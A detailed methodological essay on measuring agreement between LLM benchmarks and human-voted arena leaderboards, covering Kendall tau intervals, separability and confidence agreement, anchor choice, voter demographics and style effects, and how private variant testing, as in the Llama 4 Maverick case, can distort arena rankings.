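| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |

Each row shows how many results it took to swap first and second place. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has expert raters and carefully written questions. But they also find that robustness depends on the score gap between the models, and MT-Bench covers only six models, so a clearer winner could explain much of the difference. The basketball result shows that the problem also occurs outside language models.

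This result mainly confirms that the top two models were nearly tied. It is a worst case, because someone has to pick exactly the right two votes to remove. Removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem.

A fragile first place is therefore weak evidence that tau over a whole list is fragile. Swapping first and second place reverses only one pair, which changes tau by 0.044 with ten models and by 0.008 with 23. Lowering tau by 0.1 with 23 models would require reversing about 13 pairs, many of them too far apart for a handful of votes to reverse. The swap matters more for claims about the best model or the top five, and for coefficients that give more weight to the top ranks. With 23 models, it changes Vigna's weighted tau by about 0.037, more than four times the change in plain tau.

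### Separability, confidence agreement and the Brier score

Tau counts two models as correctly ordered even if the difference between their benchmark scores is due to chance. The Arena-Hard paper by Li and colleagues proposes three measures that take this uncertainty into account. All three use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results with replacement and recalculates every score to estimate how much the scores vary by chance. The paper used only 100 rounds for each benchmark, so the endpoints of its confidence intervals are fairly rough estimates.

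Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on a benchmark don't overlap. It needs no reference ranking and measures only how precisely the benchmark tells models apart. Requiring no overlap is stricter than testing each difference at the usual 5% level. If two equally wide intervals just touch, the difference between the scores is 2.8 times its standard error, which is significant at about the 0.6% level. Arena-Hard's design slightly raises its separability, because its anchor model scores 50% by definition and has an interval of zero width.

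Confidence agreement, as defined in the paper, compares two rankings by averaging a score over all pairs of models. A pair scores 1 if both rankings separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking cannot separate them.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average of $(\hat{P} - O)^2$ over all pairs of models, so lower is better. For each pair, $\hat{P}$ is the bootstrap probability that one model is worse than the other, and $O$ is 1 if the arena ranks that model lower and 0 if not. A probability of 90% for the arena's order scores 0.01, and 60% scores 0.16. The same probabilities for the opposite order score 0.81 and 0.36. A probability of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

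The table shows the results for the 20 models in the Arena-Hard paper, with Chatbot Arena's general English ranking as the reference. The last column, calculated from the discordant pairs, shows what each Brier score would be if the benchmark gave its predicted order a probability of 1 for every pair.

| Target benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Tau | Brier score | Brier score if always certain |
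|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

MT-Bench has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 but a confidence agreement of only 27%. The agreement is low mostly because MT-Bench lacks precision. With 160 prompts and wide confidence intervals, it separates only 43 of the 190 pairs, and nearly all the others count as zero. The low agreement therefore doesn't mean that MT-Bench contradicts the arena on most pairs.

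MT-Bench reverses more pairs than AlpacaEval but has a better Brier score, because the order of the pairs it reverses is usually uncertain in its own results. AlpacaEval's score is about what it would be if the order of every pair, including the reversed ones, were treated as certain. A weakness of the Brier score is that it treats the arena's order as the truth even for pairs whose order is uncertain in the arena.

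The published confidence agreements are inconsistent with the written definition, under which a pair can only score 1 if both rankings separate it. Chatbot Arena separates 85.8% of the pairs, so Arena-Hard's confidence agreement could be at most 85.8%, but the published value is 90.9%. MT-Bench's could be at most 22.6%, but the published value is 26.6%. No whole number of pairs out of 190 gives 90.9% either.

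The calculation probably averaged only over the pairs that the arena separates. If all three benchmarks had the same denominator, it was 143 or 154 pairs, the only totals between 100 and 190 that fit all three figures. The arena's stated separability implies 163, so the calculation may also have used slightly different arena intervals. Averaging over all 190 pairs would lower Arena-Hard's confidence agreement to 68% or 74% and MT-Bench's to 20% or 22%, depending on the original denominator, but Arena-Hard would still be far ahead.

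*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern for WizardArena, a simulated arena with an LLM judge. WizardArena has 99.1% confidence agreement and 98.0% separability, compared with 26.0% and 23.5% for MT-Bench. Reports of confidence agreement should therefore state the denominator, and their values can be safely compared with published ones only if both were calculated the same way.

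Comparing separability with agreement can help distinguish noise from real disagreement. When Li and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's GPT-4 Turbo judge with Claude 3 Opus, separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but the Spearman correlation with the arena fell from 0.93 to 0.77 and the Brier score rose from 0.069 to 0.170. The benchmark remained almost as precise, so most of the agreement was lost because Claude 3 Opus's preferences differed more from the voters' than GPT-4 Turbo's did.

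### An experiment with 22 anchors

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single anchor model, because comparing all the models with one another requires far more judgments. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much error this shortcut adds, in a larger experiment that shows the same distinction more directly.

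The researchers took 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, which include 500 difficult questions and 250 creative writing tasks. Five LLM judges each compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. Each judge's comparisons produced a full ranking of the models. The researchers then used each of the 22 models in turn as the only anchor, and compared the resulting rankings with the judge's full ranking and with Chatbot Arena scores from 11 September 2025.

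| Judge | Anchor rankings with the judge's full ranking, average tau | Anchor rankings with the arena, average tau | Full ranking with the arena, tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.901 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.873 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.902 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.904 | 0.343 | 0.333 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from an average anchor reverses about 5% of the pairs in the judge's full ranking and 26% of the pairs in the arena's ranking. (The arena figures are only possible for 21 untied models, so one model was probably missing from that comparison.) Using all the pairs instead of one anchor raises the tau with the arena by at most 0.015, and slightly lowers it for Qwen3 8B. Using a single anchor therefore accounts for very little of the average disagreement with the arena.

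The choice of anchor can still matter. With DeepSeek-V3, the best anchor for reproducing the full ranking was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model, with 0.818. Rankings based on o3 also agreed least with the arena, with a tau of 0.324, compared with 0.581 for the best anchor. Very weak models were poor anchors too.

With a very strong anchor, most prompts give little information about which of two other models is better, because both lose to the anchor. o3, for example, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of the comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest share of any anchor.

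This also limits what the benchmark can detect. A one-sided test needs 617 informative comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that wins 55% of them. At o3's rate of informative comparisons, that takes 1,372 prompts. Even the best anchor would require about 1,000, which is more than the benchmark has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing an anchor from the middle of the group and first checking its informativeness on a small sample. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors.

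However, using more prompts would not remove the disagreement with the arena. With DeepSeek-V3, the average anchor ranking agreed better with the arena as the number of prompts grew, but only up to about 600, where it agreed as well as the full ranking did. The full ranking's agreement with the arena hardly changed between 50 and 750 prompts, although it should have risen if random error from the choice of prompts were the main problem.

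Error in the arena is also unlikely to explain the disagreement. To produce a tau of 0.495 by itself, it would have to put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The error model predicts that even for the ten closely matched leaders of November 2026, the arena's ranking should have a tau of 0.77 with the true order, and the 21 models here were a more varied group. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably real, meaning that more of the same data would not remove it.

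The experiment doesn't identify the cause. The judges may apply different criteria from the voters, and the benchmark's prompts are harder than typical arena prompts. Style may also contribute, because Arena's default ranking had been style-controlled since May 2025 and the study doesn't mention a similar adjustment to the judges' verdicts.

Another study suggests that LLM judges are not the whole problem. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight LLM judges assess answers that people had already voted on in the arena. The judges' rankings of 55 models had Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of the judge in the anchor study, reached 0.94. For comparison, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation of 0.905 on the 23 models corresponded to a tau of 0.77. LLM judges can evidently rank a large set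 of models much as voters do when they see the same prompts and answers.

But the same judges exaggerated the gaps between models, rating strong ones too high and weak ones too low, with average errors of 28 to 63 points on the arena's scale. The bootstrap doesn't reveal this error, because a judge's bias is the same in every resample. Kargi and Salinas give an example from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, where Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% (±2) of its comparisons with one judge and 49.1% (±2.5) with another. The intervals correctly describe the error from sampling prompts, but the choice of judge changed the result far more.

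### An interval for tau and a ceiling to compare it with

A published tau should come with an interval that allows for error in both the benchmark and the arena. The following procedure estimates that interval and the ceiling on tau.

1. **Resample the benchmark.** Draw its prompts with repetition, using the same draw for every model, and recalculate all the scores. Keeping the prompts together matters because a difficult prompt tends to lower every model's score at once.
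2. **Resample the arena.** If the votes are available, draw them with repetition and refit the Bradley-Terry model, including style control if the reference uses it. If only the leaderboard is available, draw each model's score from a normal curve centred on the published score, with a standard deviation equal to half the width of the 95% interval divided by 1.96. This ignores any correlation between the errors.
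3. **Calculate tau for each pair of resampled rankings.** A thousand repetitions are enough for most purposes. The resampled taus will tend to be lower than the original one, because resampling adds a second dose of random error to data that already contain one. Their standard deviation is still useful, and the original tau plus or minus 1.96 times that number gives an approximate 95% interval.
4. **Estimate the ceiling.** For every pair of models, take the gap and its standard error from the resampled scores on each side, and put them into the ceiling formula.

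A researcher can quickly check the ceiling by estimating the expected tau between two runs of the arena and between two runs of the benchmark. Under the error model, the ceiling cannot exceed the square root of the product of those two taus. For the November top ten, the expected tau between two arena runs is 0.68. If the expected tau between two benchmark runs were 0.60, the ceiling would be at most $\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.60}$, or 0.64.

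Suppose this benchmark has a tau of 0.51 with the arena on those ten models, and the resampled taus have a standard deviation of 0.12. The interval runs from 0.28 to 0.75. It includes the ceiling, so random error could explain the whole shortfall, but it also includes values less than half the ceiling, so the benchmark could just as well disagree with the arena in important ways. More prompts would narrow the interval and raise the ceiling.

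If the whole interval lies clearly below the ceiling, the two rankings probably differ for reasons other than random error. A small gap is weaker evidence of this, because the estimated ceiling tends to be slightly too high. The interval applies only to the models tested, so a claim about other models also has to allow for the choice of models.

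## Checking what arena votes measure

Even with unlimited votes, an arena would only show which answers its own visitors preferred on the prompts they happened to write. A builder who uses an arena as the reference assumes that those visitors want roughly what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Readers tend to blame the benchmark when it disagrees with the arena by more than random error can explain, but the cause may be that this assumption is wrong.

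### Who votes, and on what

Arena voters are self-selected people who sought out a site that compares chatbots, and the public data contain almost nothing about them. In the log of Chatbot Arena votes up to August 2024, the only information about each voter is an identifier based on a network address. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counted 491,867 identifiers across about 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four votes each. The most active 1% of identifiers, some of which may be shared networks, accounted for 22% of the votes that the study analysed.

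Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development. They take this as a sign that developers and people who work on AI are overrepresented. Over 1,000 prompts were only greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, compared with 72.5% of all prompts, although two replies to a greeting hardly differ. Votes like these add noise, but they make up less than 1% of the total.

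The topic mix matters more, because models rank differently on different topics. Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate within each topic and compared these rankings with the overall one. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but only 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Narrow topics have noisier rankings, which lowers these correlations, but noise is unlikely to explain why three models from one company rose so far.

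A data analysis benchmark could therefore rank models the same way people who do data analysis would, yet agree poorly with the arena's Overall ranking. A benchmark with the same mix of prompts as the arena will agree well with that ranking, even if the benchmark's readers mostly do other kinds of work.

Compar:IA, the French government's arena, has different users. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a site for people with no technical knowledge, which requires no account and does not pay its users. Schools and universities use it widely, and a national digital-skills programme expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. By February 2026 the site had over 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French. Science, technology and education made up 32% of the topic labels. Termignon and colleagues call the site's leaderboard indicative and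 say its main role is exploratory and educational.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared this arena's ranking with LMArena's in July 2026. The Spearman correlation was 0.79 with LMArena's overall ranking (49 shared models) and 0.78 with its French ranking (40 shared models). Matching the language didn't raise the correlation, although the French ranking is noisier and covers fewer models. Differences in the voters and their tasks may matter more than language. Benchmark builders can also use the 0.79 for comparison, since a benchmark with a similar correlation on a similar set of models agrees with LMArena about as well as a second human-voted arena does.

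One strength of the arena is that its prompts are requests that people really made, which is true of few fixed test sets. Jung and colleagues also built an interface that lets readers with different needs select topics, weight them and see the new ranking. A benchmark builder can do the same with public votes, but the confidence intervals will be wider.

### Preferring an answer and picking the right one

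Arena asks voters which answer is better, and a voter who can't solve the problem may prefer a wrong answer. Jung and colleagues tested this on maths prompts with a definite solution. They had two LLMs check the answers and kept the 2,143 prompts on which the checkers agreed. On 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include some ties. Voters made mistakes on problems that took careful calculation, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots.

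On another 67% of the prompts both answers were correct, yet voters chose a winner in 56% of these cases. The maths votes therefore include more choices between two correct answers than between a correct and an incorrect one.

Voters' random mistakes average out over many votes, but a consistent preference for one model's style can change the ranking. Suppose model A solves 80% of maths problems and model B solves 70%, independently of each other. In 100 battles, on average, only A is right in 24 and only B in 14. If voters pick the right answer 74% of the time, A wins about 21 of these 38 battles. In the other 62, both models are right or both are wrong. If those split evenly, A wins about 52 battles in total, so enough votes will put the more accurate model first. But if voters prefer B's style and B wins 54% of those 62, the two models are about level, and any higher share puts B ahead.

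In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much accuracy affects votes, using 115,396 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. An LLM scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but mainly at the bottom of the scale. With model and style held equal, an average voter would have a 73% chance of choosing an answer scored 7 over one scored 3, but only a 57% chance of choosing a 10 over a 7. Making an answer one standard deviation longer would win it 60% of votes, so length can outweigh the difference between a good answer and a perfect one. The accuracy scores are rough, though. When the researchers grouped them into low, middle and high, a second LLM put 81% of answers in the same group.

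Voters also struggle to judge longer work. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) describes an arena where people submit their own datasets and compare two complete analyses. It has 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. On a sample of 500 pairs, people chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than three LLM judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges' explanations put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. This doesn't prove the judges were right, because their explanations may not reflect what drove their choices and the tasks had no answer key. But a benchmark that rewards careful statistics could disagree with this arena for a good reason.

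The best evidence that preferences can still rank models by accuracy comes from LLM judges. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five benchmarks with known answers and removed any multiple-choice options. An LLM then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. The table compares this ranking with the accuracy ranking when the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The pair counts and taus are calculated from the published percentages.

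| Benchmark | Models | Discordant pairs | Tau with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 4 of 66 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 | 26 of 351 | 0.85 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 6 of 78 | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 4 of 45 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 11 of 55 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.80. In their ICML 2026 slides, Remeli and Hardt report a tau above 0.79 across the five benchmarks. This must also be an average, because the tau for SimpleQA is well below 0.79.

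The SimpleQA result is still impressive, because the judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When it marked each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers, the share of discordant pairs rose from 20% to 38%. Comparing answers can apparently work even when the judge can't answer the question, and voters often can't either.

Superficial features of the answers helped the preference ranking agree with accuracy. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, but a ranking based only on these pairs still had a tau of 0.68 with accuracy. One reason was that less accurate models more often repeated themselves after giving their final answer, which judges disliked. In an experiment on 500 pairs, adding such repetition to an answer lowered its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The added repetition had no clear effect when only one of the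 two answers was correct.

However, the judges were models instructed to choose the answer they were more confident was correct, while arena voters are people with no such instruction. The comparison was also fairly easy, because Remeli and Hardt dropped models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, and the candidates ranged from tiny models to Claude Opus 4. The study shows that pairwise comparison doesn't by itself destroy information about accuracy, but it doesn't show that arena voters provide that information.

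There is some evidence that arena votes track capability. Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with GPQA Diamond on 32 models, and 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index on 38. These sets probably contain many pairs of models that differ widely in ability, so the correlations are weak evidence of agreement on close competitors. Among close competitors, agreement with an arena is likely to understate the quality of a benchmark with an answer key, and will overstate the quality of one whose judge shares the voters' taste for polish.

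### When voters want different things

A single ranking can hide complete disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. Suppose 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and the other 40% in reverse. In every pair, the model earlier in the alphabet gets 60% of the votes, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is alphabetical. A benchmark that perfectly measured what the 40% want would have a tau of −1 with this ranking.

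The example also includes a second public of ten equal groups with more mixed tastes. Votes on every pair again split 60 to 40, so the ranking is the same, but each user's favourite is a, b or c. The top three would therefore make a good shortlist for this public, but a useless one for 40% of the other public. Because both publics produce identical vote totals, nobody could use the totals to tell which public an arena has.

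Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking method with a guarantee for large minorities. Ideally, for any top $k$ models, no more than $1/k$ of users should prefer any one excluded model to all $k$ of them. The alphabetical ranking fails this for the top three, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Their method guarantees the condition only up to a constant factor, and it did better than Bradley-Terry in tests based on LMArena data. But it requires many comparisons from each user, and the log up to August 2024 has fewer than four votes per identifier.

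Disagreements among real voters are less clear-cut. According to Fradkin and colleagues, an average user would choose an answer with a table over the same answer without one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without the table. About 46% dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter answers. An estimated 16% give no weight to accuracy as the LLM scored it, while the user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight.

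To measure how much these differences matter, the researchers simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimates and let them choose among ten models. The baseline always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user.

| How the answer is chosen | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| One model for each user, based on their tastes | 55% |
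| Best of ten Gemini 2.5 Pro answers for each user | 61% |
| Best of ten models' answers for each user | 65% |

For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model was different from the average user's. But giving each user their own best model won only 55% of the time, so the difference must be small for many of them. Still, a 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 points on the arena scale, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place on the Text board in November 2026. The 65% figure exaggerates the differences between models, because much of that gain comes from having ten answers to choose from and would remain if one model wrote them all.

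Choosing for each user also lowered the average score on a benchmark index from 70 to 63. Even a sound benchmark of general capability could therefore rank models differently from how particular users would.

These are predictions from a statistical model, and no real user received the chosen answers. The analysis treats every vote as coming from a different person, so someone who wants a table one day and not the next would look like two people with different tastes. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits the votes equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers.

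On political questions, voters can disagree because of their values as well as their taste. Jung and colleagues found 81 votes with a winner where one answer took a side in a historical or political dispute and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of them, with a 95% interval from 44% to 65%. Because the votes split almost evenly, a change in who votes could change which kind of answer wins.

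A company that has to pick one model for all its staff still needs an average ranking. But an average ranking is a poor standard for a benchmark meant for a particular group, such as people who want short, plain answers, and will make that benchmark look worse than it is. It also makes benchmarks whose judge has average tastes look better than they are, although their top model may be the wrong choice for many readers.

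### Whether style should count

An arena can remove the estimated effect of style from its scores, but that doesn't show whether the effect was a flaw. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length, vocabulary and other features. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds. For bold text, the increase in odds was 16% in conversations with one prompt and 3% in longer ones, but people choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

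Bold text may sway voters regardless of what the answer says, or better models may organise their answers better. Both explanations predict that models that format more will have higher unadjusted ratings, and they do, with a Pearson correlation of 0.60. If style is mostly a bias, adjusting for it should bring the arena's ranking closer to benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The table shows the Spearman correlations for three versions of the Compar:IA ranking. The last column also adjusts for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

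| Compared with | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LMArena, unadjusted | 49 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| LMArena, style-controlled | 49 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven capability benchmarks in the study, though every difference was within random error. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, which were among the biggest changes. Neither model was in the comparison with the Epoch index, so that comparison can't show whether those moves were improvements.

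One argument for counting style is that presentation is part of a useful answer, since a reader has to find the answer before using it. Remeli and Hardt's results show that superficial features can also be clues to accuracy. Voters don't simply reward length, either. When Jung and colleagues examined votes between two correct maths answers, 50% of the winners were notably concise, 48% gave extra explanation, and some did both.

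The best argument for leaving style out is that users can change it. Fradkin and colleagues added a description of each simulated user's preferences to the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 100 prompts, the new answers had a predicted win rate of 68% against the model's original ones, slightly higher than the 65% from choosing among ten models. Much of the gain came from preferences about links. If a sentence in the prompt can change the style, a buyer should care more about qualities that a prompt can't change. But many people never write such instructions, and for them a model's default style matters.

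Whether style should count therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to predict. The unadjusted arena ranking is a fair reference for a benchmark that predicts satisfaction with a chatbot's ordinary answers, because style is part of that satisfaction. It is an unfair reference for a benchmark of reasoning or knowledge, and it makes LLM-judged benchmarks that reward long, heavily formatted answers look better than they should. But the style-adjusted ranking can penalise a benchmark of clear explanation for rewarding good organisation. To separate bias from quality, researchers would have to show voters the same content in different formats.

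### Rising standards

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The model may have changed, but the users' standards may also have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* separates these explanations using Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It keeps only models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with public weights, which leaves 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 model pairs. It then compares each pair only with itself over time, so that a trend can't come from better models joining the site.

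For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both periods compared, from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Harder prompts explain little of the rise, which was still 1.63 points a month after adjusting for language, coding, maths and difficulty, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. The rise also remained after adjusting for changes to the website.

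The voters themselves seem to have become harsher. Votes from the same identifier became 1.90 points harsher each month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The log contains no prompt text, so a subtle change in what people asked remains possible.

The order of the models was much steadier. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend in 2024. Its estimated change over about seven months was zero, give or take 1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. On average, voters rejected more answers but didn't change which of two models they preferred, though opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out. The stronger model's share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and models.

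Even if the models stay in the same order, stricter voting can shrink the gaps between them on a leaderboard that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 66.5% of the votes that have a winner. If the share of votes that have a winner falls from 70% to 56%, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 82 points to 65. The smaller gap doesn't affect tau if all the votes come from the same period.

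Pooling old and new votes could affect the arena ranking. A newer model that wins 67.5% of the later votes against the same opponent would lead that opponent by only 69 points, less than the older model's lead of 82. The leaderboard could then rank the newer model below the older one, and a benchmark that ranked them correctly would appear to be wrong. Direct battles between the two models would reduce this risk.

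Benchmarks that ask people for absolute ratings have a bigger problem, because newer models face stricter raters. Such a benchmark may disagree with an arena even if its raters would choose between two answers the same way arena voters do. One remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the evaluation and subtract the monthly change in their ratings. In the study, an adjustment based on other models' pairs reduced the average rise for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

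AlpacaEval's agreement with the arena fell after the benchmark was released. The steady order in the 2024 votes makes it less likely that this happened because the arena's ranking of the original models had changed. However, those votes end eight months before the arena ranking that Liu and colleagues used.

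## Checking how the arena leaderboard is put together

An arena ranking also depends on decisions voters don't make. The site's operators choose which models to show, how often to show them and when to retire them, and developers have some say in which of their results become public. These decisions can reverse the order of closely ranked models, and a benchmark that ranks those models correctly will then seem wrong.

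In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how Chatbot Arena handled 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined about two million battles, old snapshots of the leaderboard, and 5,864 battles they collected themselves. Several of the researchers, including Singh, work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the result. They began the project after noticing that one of those models was appearing less often than proprietary ones.

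### Private tests before Llama 4

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled roughly 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 unreleased models on the main arena to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They attributed another 16 on the vision arena to Meta, which released Llama 4 soon afterwards. The method is approximate because the answers can be wrong, and several of LMArena's own experimental models gave their identity as ChatGPT.

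Developers saw their private scores and didn't have to publish them. Singh and colleagues had no access to those scores, so they couldn't tell how far apart Meta's variants scored or how Meta chose between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed practice that favoured a few companies. LMArena rejects this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues had already written that Cohere learned of the practice only by asking in November 2024, and that it submitted its private variants for their experiment. They also found no private models from academic labs. Both accounts can be true, since a policy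 may be open to everyone while only a few large companies know how much they can use it.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests $N$ identical copies of a model. All have the same true score, but each measured score has a standard error of $s$. Some copies will score higher than others by chance, and a developer who publishes only the highest score is publishing the one that chance raised the most.

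The highest score is below a given value only if all $N$ scores are. With $\Phi(x)$ again standing for the share of a normal curve below $x$, the probability that the highest score is less than $x$ standard errors above the truth is $\Phi(x)^N$. The expected inflation is therefore

$$s \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the normal curve at $x$. This comes to $0.56s$ for two copies and $1.54s$ for ten.

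Singh and colleagues estimate $s$ as about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes, assuming evenly matched opponents. The formula fits the real leaderboard well. For 7,252 votes, it gives a 95% interval of ±8 points, the same as Claude Fable 5's published interval in July 2026. The table applies the formula to 3,000 votes, the number in the dispute over the paper, and to 1,000 votes, the current minimum for a listing.

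| Identical variants tested | Expected inflation | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 *s* | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 *s* | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 *s* | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 *s* | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 *s* | 25 | 14 |

Adjacent models in the top ten on the Text board in late November 2026 were about 3 points apart on average, so an extra 10 points would move a model up about three places. In a test on models of widely different strength, 10 points would hardly change tau.

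Singh and colleagues report larger effects. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, their formula gives a gain of 17.7 points because it uses an upper bound, while the exact expected value is 14. LMArena's simulation gave about 11. These figures are fairly close, and the main disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. LMArena objected to a plot showing a gain of more than 100 points. The paper's main text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary in the paper still gives 100 for ten.

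*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on that plot, objects that such simulations mix luck with real differences between the variants. This is a fair criticism. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the share of the winner's lead that comes from luck is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

One of the paper's examples has 50 variants, a $\sigma$ of 20 points and an $s$ of 6.3. The winner should score about 47 points above the average variant. Only 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 reflect a real preference among arena voters.

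Those 43 points can also be a problem for an agreement test. A variant that a developer picked because arena voters liked it may be no better at the task the benchmark measures. Its arena rank will then be higher than its benchmark rank, and collecting more votes won't close the gap.

As LMArena points out, the inflation due to luck fades as new votes arrive, but how fast depends on whether the leaderboard keeps the early votes. If it pools $n$ votes from private testing with $m$ later ones, $n/(n+m)$ of this inflation remains. With 3,000 private votes, 60% remains after 2,000 new votes and 10% after 27,000.

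Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real arena. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The gap is indeed noise, at about 1.1 standard errors, but a developer can still gain from noise by picking the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

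### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because the model didn't seem better than those ranked below it. The arena had ranked "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one Meta had released.

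In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said that the ranked model was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 battles for review, promised to add the released version of the model to the arena, and said it was updating its policies.

Arena voters judged an experimental version of Maverick, so anyone who paired its arena rank with benchmark scores for the released version was comparing two models under one name, even if every vote was honest and accurate. Suppose that, in a test with ten models, the experimental version ranks second in the arena, while the benchmark correctly ranks the released version tenth. This mismatch alone creates eight discordant pairs and lowers tau by 0.36. With 23 models, the same eight pairs would lower it by only 0.06.

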